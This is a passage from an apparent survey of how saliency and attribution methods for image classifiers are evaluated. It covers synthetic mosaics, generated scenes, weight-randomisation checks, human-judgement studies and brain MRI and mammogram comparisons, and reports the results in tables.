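KernelSHAP's good result supports the suspicion that its near-random maps in the 2026 comparison came from Captum's default settings. Fresz and colleagues used 64 square regions and 1,500 mutants per mosaic, while Captum's defaults use far more features and far fewer mutants. Grad-CAM came first on VGG11, so its 0% on the red panda images also looks more like a problem with the set-up than a failure of the method.

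LIME may have come first partly because its maps mark only the selected segments, while the other methods' maps also include many weak scores spread over the mosaic. Leaving out weak scores can raise precision without improving how a method ranks pixels. Fresz and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a method that gives all its attribution to one correct pixel gets a perfect score.

The networks' mistakes also affect the results. ResNet50 put the target class first on 63% of the ImageNet mosaics, and VGG11 on only 35%. When a network doesn't recognise the target, a map that highlights the wrong photographs may accurately reflect that error.

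Fresz and colleagues measured how consistent the ranking of methods was across different mosaics, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole, and 0.25 for two similar breeds of mountain dog. This fits the concern about shared features in the grid pointing game. Mosaics work best when the classes look nothing alike, because otherwise it is unclear which photographs contain the evidence.

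No method did well on every measure. One measure, specificity, is the share of the attribution on the wrong photographs that is negative. The best average specificity on ResNet50 and ImageNet was below 0.6, so the methods were poor at identifying evidence against a label.

### Computer-generated scenes

Generated images let researchers control the evidence without masking anything. *FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. A researcher can remove the beak and generate the image again, which produces a bird without a beak instead of a bird with a black patch on its face. Every species has all five parts, so removing one never turns the bird into another species.

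Five parts have only 32 combinations, so one can run the classifier on all of them for each bird and calculate every part's exact Shapley value or responsibility. These values could then serve as the right answers for LIME, SHAP or ReX. Comparing each method with the quantity it is meant to estimate would test sampling and region errors separately from the choice of definition.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses simpler evidence, placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods with coarse maps. The right answer is the whole shape, assuming the classifier uses nothing else. The background is unlikely to reveal the label, but one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle, so this test has the same problem as the one with the panda's face.

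Newer benchmarks include *XAI-Units* (2025), which is modeled on software unit tests, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026).

### Scrambling the network

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing which pixels matter. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the attribution maps from before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned, and may only be tracing the edges in the photograph.

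Sun and colleagues say that DeepCover meets this requirement because its explanations changed as a network was trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment several times to reduce the influence of DeepCover's random mutants. But query-only methods meet the requirement easily, because they calculate their scores from the classifier's outputs, so scrambling the weights will normally change the map. A map of fresh random noise also passes, since it is different every time. Fresz and colleagues point out that failing such a test reveals a problem, but passing it is not enough to justify trust.

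A method's failure on the test can also be misleading. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld criticised the test in 2021, and Fresz and colleagues summarise the objection as a possible selection bias in checks that ignore the task. The choice of images could introduce such a bias. If every image is a white digit on a black background, any method that multiplies its scores by the pixel values will highlight the digit, whether the weights are trained or random, so the two maps will look alike even if the underlying scores are completely different.

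### From artificial images to ordinary photographs

The tools rank differently even between artificial tests. DeepCover did better than CET on the red panda images, where the evidence is in one piece, but much worse on the Photobombing images, where a patch can split the evidence. A good result on one test is therefore most relevant to photographs whose evidence is arranged similarly.

Most planted evidence is compact, has sharp edges and occurs once, whereas evidence in ordinary photographs is often redundant. MultEx, for example, found separate sufficient sets in most of the ImageNet photographs it searched. A method that finds only one set could do very well on the red panda images and still give an incomplete account of most photographs.

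Success on artificial images may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The search in WaFR, the method for very large images, helped on artificial scenes but not on ordinary photographs. The photographs were also much smaller than the scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

Knowing why a method fails a test makes it easier to predict whether it will also fail on ordinary images. Grad-CAM highlighted a disconnected photograph because it averages gradients over the whole image. It also averages them over the whole of an ordinary photograph of two dogs, so it could highlight both dogs even if the network relied on only one.

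## Evidence from human judgement and medical images

Researchers use human judgement to evaluate attribution maps in three ways. They compare the maps with outlines people have drawn around objects, test whether the maps help people predict a classifier's output or correct its mistakes, and ask specialists such as radiologists whether the maps make sense to them. A map that passes one of these tests can still fail the others.

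### Overlap with outlines drawn by people

In their 2026 comparison, Chockler and colleagues also used the object outlines in VOC and ECSSD to measure what percentage of each extracted explanation lay inside the object:

| Classifier and photographs | ReX | LIME | KernelSHAP | GradientShap | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, VOC | 64 | 30 | 16 | 29 | 29 | 32 |
| ViT, VOC | 55 | 26 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 17 |
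| ConvNeXt, VOC | 63 | 30 | 17 | 33 | 29 | 33 |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | 62 | 65 | 24 | 54 | 55 | 67 |
| ViT, ECSSD | 53 | 55 | 25 | 41 | 45 | 25 |
| ConvNeXt, ECSSD | 57 | 58 | 25 | 57 | 50 | 68 |

If KernelSHAP is again used as a stand-in for a random order, the objects fill an estimated 17% of a VOC photograph and 25% of an ECSSD photograph. All the other tools except Grad-CAM on the vision transformer do better than this random baseline.

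ReX leads by a wide margin on VOC. On ECSSD, Grad-CAM leads on both convolutional networks and LIME leads narrowly on the transformer. Oddly, on ResNet50, LIME falls from 65% on ECSSD to 30% on VOC and Grad-CAM falls from 67% to 32%, while ReX stays almost the same. Smaller objects could explain part of the fall, but not why ReX's score barely changes. Anyone relying on ReX's lead on VOC should first check that the evaluation code compared every tool with the same outlines.

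The percentages also don't account for the size of the explanations. Chockler and colleagues point out that a small explanation has fewer stray pixels in absolute terms. For ResNet50 on ECSSD, multiplying the average explanation size by the average share of stray pixels gives an estimate of how much of the image the stray pixels cover: about 1.6% for ReX, 2.8% for Grad-CAM and 3.5% for LIME. The percentages also don't penalise an explanation for leaving out most of the object, so a single pixel on the object would score 100%.

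Even a secure lead on this measure would be evidence that a method's maps are plausible, not that they are faithful, unless the classifier relies on the object. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would score close to zero against an outline of the animal. Researchers can partly check what a classifier relies on by masking everything outside the outline, and then masking only the object. If the classifier keeps its label when the background is masked but loses it when the object is masked, a map that lies mostly outside the outline is doubtful. This check doesn't show which part of the object matters.

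### Recognising an object from its highest-ranked pixels

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game for which 76 people registered and played 3,836 rounds. Each round began with an almost black image. Every four seconds the website revealed more pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and the player had a minute to name the object from a list of 17 classes. The rankings came from three attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 and from ClickMe, an earlier game in which people marked the parts of an image that help to recognise it.

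| Source of the ranking | Rounds with a correct answer | Average pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People (ClickMe) | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with typical parts it has learned, had the highest rate but also revealed the most pixels. The machine rankings did about as well as the human ranking, although they correlated only weakly with it. Many of the occlusion and ProtoPNet maps had no correlation with the human ranking or a slightly negative one. A map can therefore rank pixels differently from people and still reveal enough for them to recognise the object.

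However, people can recognise a rocket from a few thousand pixels without understanding the classifier. A map that highlighted the object would do well in this game whatever the network used to classify the image. Dawoud and colleagues also acknowledge that showing only the top 10% to 15% of an image can hide evidence that a network relies on a shortcut.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

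A stricter test is whether people who have seen some maps can predict the classifier's answers on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three training sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. After each session, they predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map can reveal the answer without teaching anything about how the classifier works.

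One group saw no maps. Another saw maps that don't depend on the classifier and show what stands out visually in the photograph. No participant saw more than one kind of map, so practice with one method could not help with another.

The images came from three tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it told two families of leaves apart by details that people without training in botany don't know. In the third, it confused kit foxes with red foxes in ImageNet photographs, and half of its answers were wrong. The scores below are each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit:

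| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, raising average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains. Only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant gains on the leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

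Colin and colleagues then found that a method's deletion score did not predict its usefulness. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. They call this alarming, because such scores drive the development of new methods. But the result may be due more to the deletion test than to faithfulness itself, because the test rewards scattered maps, which are also hard for people to read. Either way, developers can't use the deletion score to choose maps that help people.

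Their explanation for the foxes is that attribution maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. If the classifier relies on the animal's ears, a map can highlight the ears of both species, but the user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, colour or texture. With huskies and wolves, the location is enough, because a map that highlights the background shows that the classifier is using the background to tell them apart.

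To test this idea, Colin and colleagues compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using LPIPS, a measure designed to approximate human judgements of visual similarity. The maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. This supports the explanation, but there were only three tasks, and they also differed in the classifier and its error rate. A stronger test would keep the classifier and task the same and vary only how similar the highlighted regions look.

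### Deciding whether the classifier is right

Users often need to decide whether to accept a particular label from a classifier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that ResNet-34 represented most similarly to the one being judged. One type of heat map came from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using any information from ResNet-34.

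| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three heat maps were not significant, and the training photographs did significantly better than two of them. On dog breeds, participants who saw Extremal Perturbations or the training photographs did significantly worse than those who saw neither. Two thirds of the photographs in the test pool had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. Rejecting every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs. Participants accepted too many wrong labels, and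 on the altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make them agree with the network's mistake.

The heat maps appear more useful on unaltered photographs weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur in ImageNet. There, automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold was right 81% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 85%, and people with heat maps reached up to 89%. But people shown the map of the most prominent object also improved, so the heat maps may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the object, which doesn't require any information about the classifier.

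Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heat maps that matched human bounding boxes led to better decisions. Across three measures of overlap, the correlation between overlap and users' accuracy was never above 0.22 and usually close to zero. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed the object, since they could see the photograph. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, six who saw training photographs averaged 77% accuracy and five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68%.

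Neither study reports results for LIME, SHAP, SFL or ReX. Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP, the plain gradient and integrated gradients in a pilot, but dropped all three because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

### How much does faithfulness matter to users?

Comparing existing methods cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their maps also differ in sharpness, size and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing the explanations themselves. They invented a time-series classifier, so they knew which stretch of each curve determined the classifier's answer. They then showed 200 people highlighted stretches that overlapped the right one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants saw 20 new curves with highlighting and predicted the classifier's answers.

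Participants predicted less accurately with explanations at 70% or 55% overlap than with perfect (100%) ones. Accuracy did not differ between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore affects understanding, but a small improvement in a faithfulness score may not help users. The study used curves instead of photographs, which prevented participants from relying on what they already knew about animals or objects. With images, accuracy may fall at different levels of overlap.

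Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some participants who made accurate predictions described the wrong rule when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the classifier correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so high ratings are not a reliable sign of accuracy when explanations are flawed.

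Ratings are still common. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether the maps made them trust the classifier. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a more objective task, in which 200 participants say which of two objects in a photograph a heat map points to. This tests whether a map is readable, but a readable map can still point to the wrong object. Baer and colleagues also describe a comparison of three attribution methods on ImageNet by Kares and colleagues, in which ratings, objective tasks and computed scores did not all rank the same method best.

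### Small pixel sets from different networks

Minimal pixel sets make it possible to compare networks as well as methods. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 networks, three from each of five families:

| Family | Average share of the image in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% | 88–89% |
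| EVA (very large vision transformers) | 5–7% | 89% |
| ViT | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest that the smallest pixel sets may be a sign of overfitting, and they worry about networks that confidently classify an image from so little of it. But size also depends on how well a network copes with masking. ReX tests images that are mostly blank, and a network that is easily confused by them needs more visible pixels, even if it uses the same evidence as other networks in an ordinary photograph. They raise this possibility too. Repeating the comparison with several masking values would help to separate the two explanations.

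The sets also lay in different places. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in the first set + pixels in the second set)

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. Between the best networks of each family, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in size account for some of this. If a set covering 5.4% of the image lay entirely inside one covering 23%, their Dice coefficient would still be only 0.38. The measured value for the EVA and Inception networks with roughly these average sizes was 0.14, so location must differ as well.

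However, low overlap doesn't prove that two networks use different evidence. Both might assign the same label from any one of the four patches in the starfish photograph, while ReX returns one patch for the first network and another for the second. If each network keeps the label when given the other's pixel set, the two can use the same evidence.

Sets for wrong labels were larger than those for correct labels by an average of 2.6% of the image. The researchers propose using set size after classification as a warning that a label may be wrong. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between networks, so the warning would at least have to be calibrated for each network.

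A person may learn little from one of these sets. In one photograph, the best networks all labelled a grey fox "hyena", and their sets lay around the middle and rear of its body. None included the black-striped tail that people would look for. The sets show that the networks didn't need the tail, but they don't show what made the body look like a hyena's. In another photograph, two networks had very similar sets, but one answered "television" and the other "home theater". The same location can support different answers, which is the limit Colin and colleagues found in their work with foxes.

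A small set of pixels can still be readable. Dawoud and colleagues' players often recognised objects from about 5% of the image, though they chose from only 17 distinctive classes. But users who have already seen the whole photograph learn nothing new from recognising the object. For most of their paper, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake avoid calling the sets explanations, and they leave open whether people would find them useful.

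### Brain scans

Maps that work on photographs may fail on medical scans, which look much more alike and can have small but important details. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) compared five tools on a ResNet50 that detects brain tumours. The scans came from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, and a radiologist had outlined the tumours. The researchers excluded images in which the network had missed the tumour, leaving 1,252. They used the tools' default settings, except that they set the number of mutants to 2,000 for the query-only tools that had this setting.

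| Tool | Dice coefficient with the outline | Separate regions per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

The query-only tools failed for different reasons. LIME's segments were usually larger than the relevant anatomy and had no medical meaning. Masking with its default value also changes little in a scan made of large, even areas. SHAP (here the version that uses Owen values) usually included the tumour but also highlighted scattered regions around the brain, each of which a doctor would have to check. It sometimes returned an empty map because no mutant changed the label.

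RISE often highlighted the front of the head. Its masks covered only about 10% of the image, so 77% of the mutants kept the label "tumour". The researchers used the same random masks for every scan, and these almost never covered the front of the head. Those pixels were visible in nearly every mutant that kept the label, so their scores were inflated. Larger and more varied masks would probably have reduced the problem, so the result is stronger evidence against the default settings than against RISE's formula.

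ReX came first on every measure, but its developers ran the comparison on a single collection of scans. ReX's Dice coefficient of 0.42 is also low. If an explanation with that score were the same size as the tumour, 58% of the explanation would lie outside the tumour. Some of ReX's explanations had straight edges that cut through the tumour. The later *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* reports the same two Dice coefficients for ReX and Grad-CAM but more cautiously calls their performance "comparable". The standard deviations are about 0.2 for both, so the averages are a poor guide to which tool will do better on a particular scan.

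These comparisons also assume that the network relies on the tumour itself. Blake and colleagues argue that it must, because its input is single slices and tumours appear as brighter areas. But they also found that the network treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, so a faithful map would sometimes highlight an eye and score lower as a result. The tumours are also gliomas, for which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspected that a classifier used swelling outside the outline.

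ReX's developers have since extended it to three-dimensional scans and tried the extension on a network that detects strokes (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *3D ReX*).

### Mammograms judged by radiologists

Comparing maps with an outline takes less work than asking doctors to judge them, but doctors can say what is wrong with a map. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan applied LIME, SHAP and RISE to a small network that labels breast tumours benign or malignant, with 96% accuracy on 56 test images. For each image, they took the pixels in LIME's six highest-scoring segments and the same number of top-scoring pixels from each of the other two methods. On average, LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. Random selections would also overlap, on average by the percentage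 of the image selected, so these figures don't show how far the agreement exceeds chance.

Two radiologists then scored the maps for ten mammograms from 0, for complete disagreement with their own opinion, to 3, for complete agreement. Neither gave any map a 3. The totals, out of a possible 30, were:

| | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Second radiologist | 4 | 4 | 7 |

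Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, perhaps because it scores pixels instead of segments. Only the first radiologist's scores support this, as the second ranked SHAP first. Ten images and two readers are too few to rank the methods. The low scores overall are more informative than the ranking. The radiologists said the maps highlighted fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant areas, but did not highlight features such as the shape and margin of a mass.

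It is less clear that the attribution methods were at fault. All three tended to highlight the background in the same images, usually those with an irregular breast shape. Rafferty and colleagues blame the methods because the network was so accurate, but an accurate network can still rely on a shortcut. The mammograms came from two collections that look different, and the network may have learned cues specific to each. The simplest check is to mask the highlighted background and run the network again.

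### Showing what would change a diagnosis

For a label such as "healthy", which may leave an attribution map nothing to highlight, a counterfactual image can show what change would lead to a different answer. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, build such images from ReX's explanations:

1. Take a scan that the classifier calls healthy, and find the most similar scan that it calls diseased.
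2. Look up ReX's explanation of the diseased scan and collect its pixel values.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the position of that explanation.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the collected values, running the classifier after each step.
5. If the label doesn't change within a set distance from the original, try a larger rectangle.
6. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered area.

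The method was tested on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The better version, which used complete explanations, changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. Two existing methods that use image generators could also change many labels, but usually by altering the image much more. On the skin photographs, these two methods succeeded more often than the new one once larger changes were allowed.

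This shows users how the pixels had to change, which is part of the "what" that attribution maps leave out. It also avoids a second network, whose biases might affect the result. However, the experiment is only weak evidence that ReX's ranking is faithful, because none of the comparison methods took pixel values from regions chosen by LIME or Grad-CAM, and any bright pixels from a tumour might have worked as well.

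The altered images don't have to look like real disease. If a change that no doctor would recognise as a tumour makes the classifier predict one, the change exposes a fault in the classifier. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether clinicians can use the images to find such faults.
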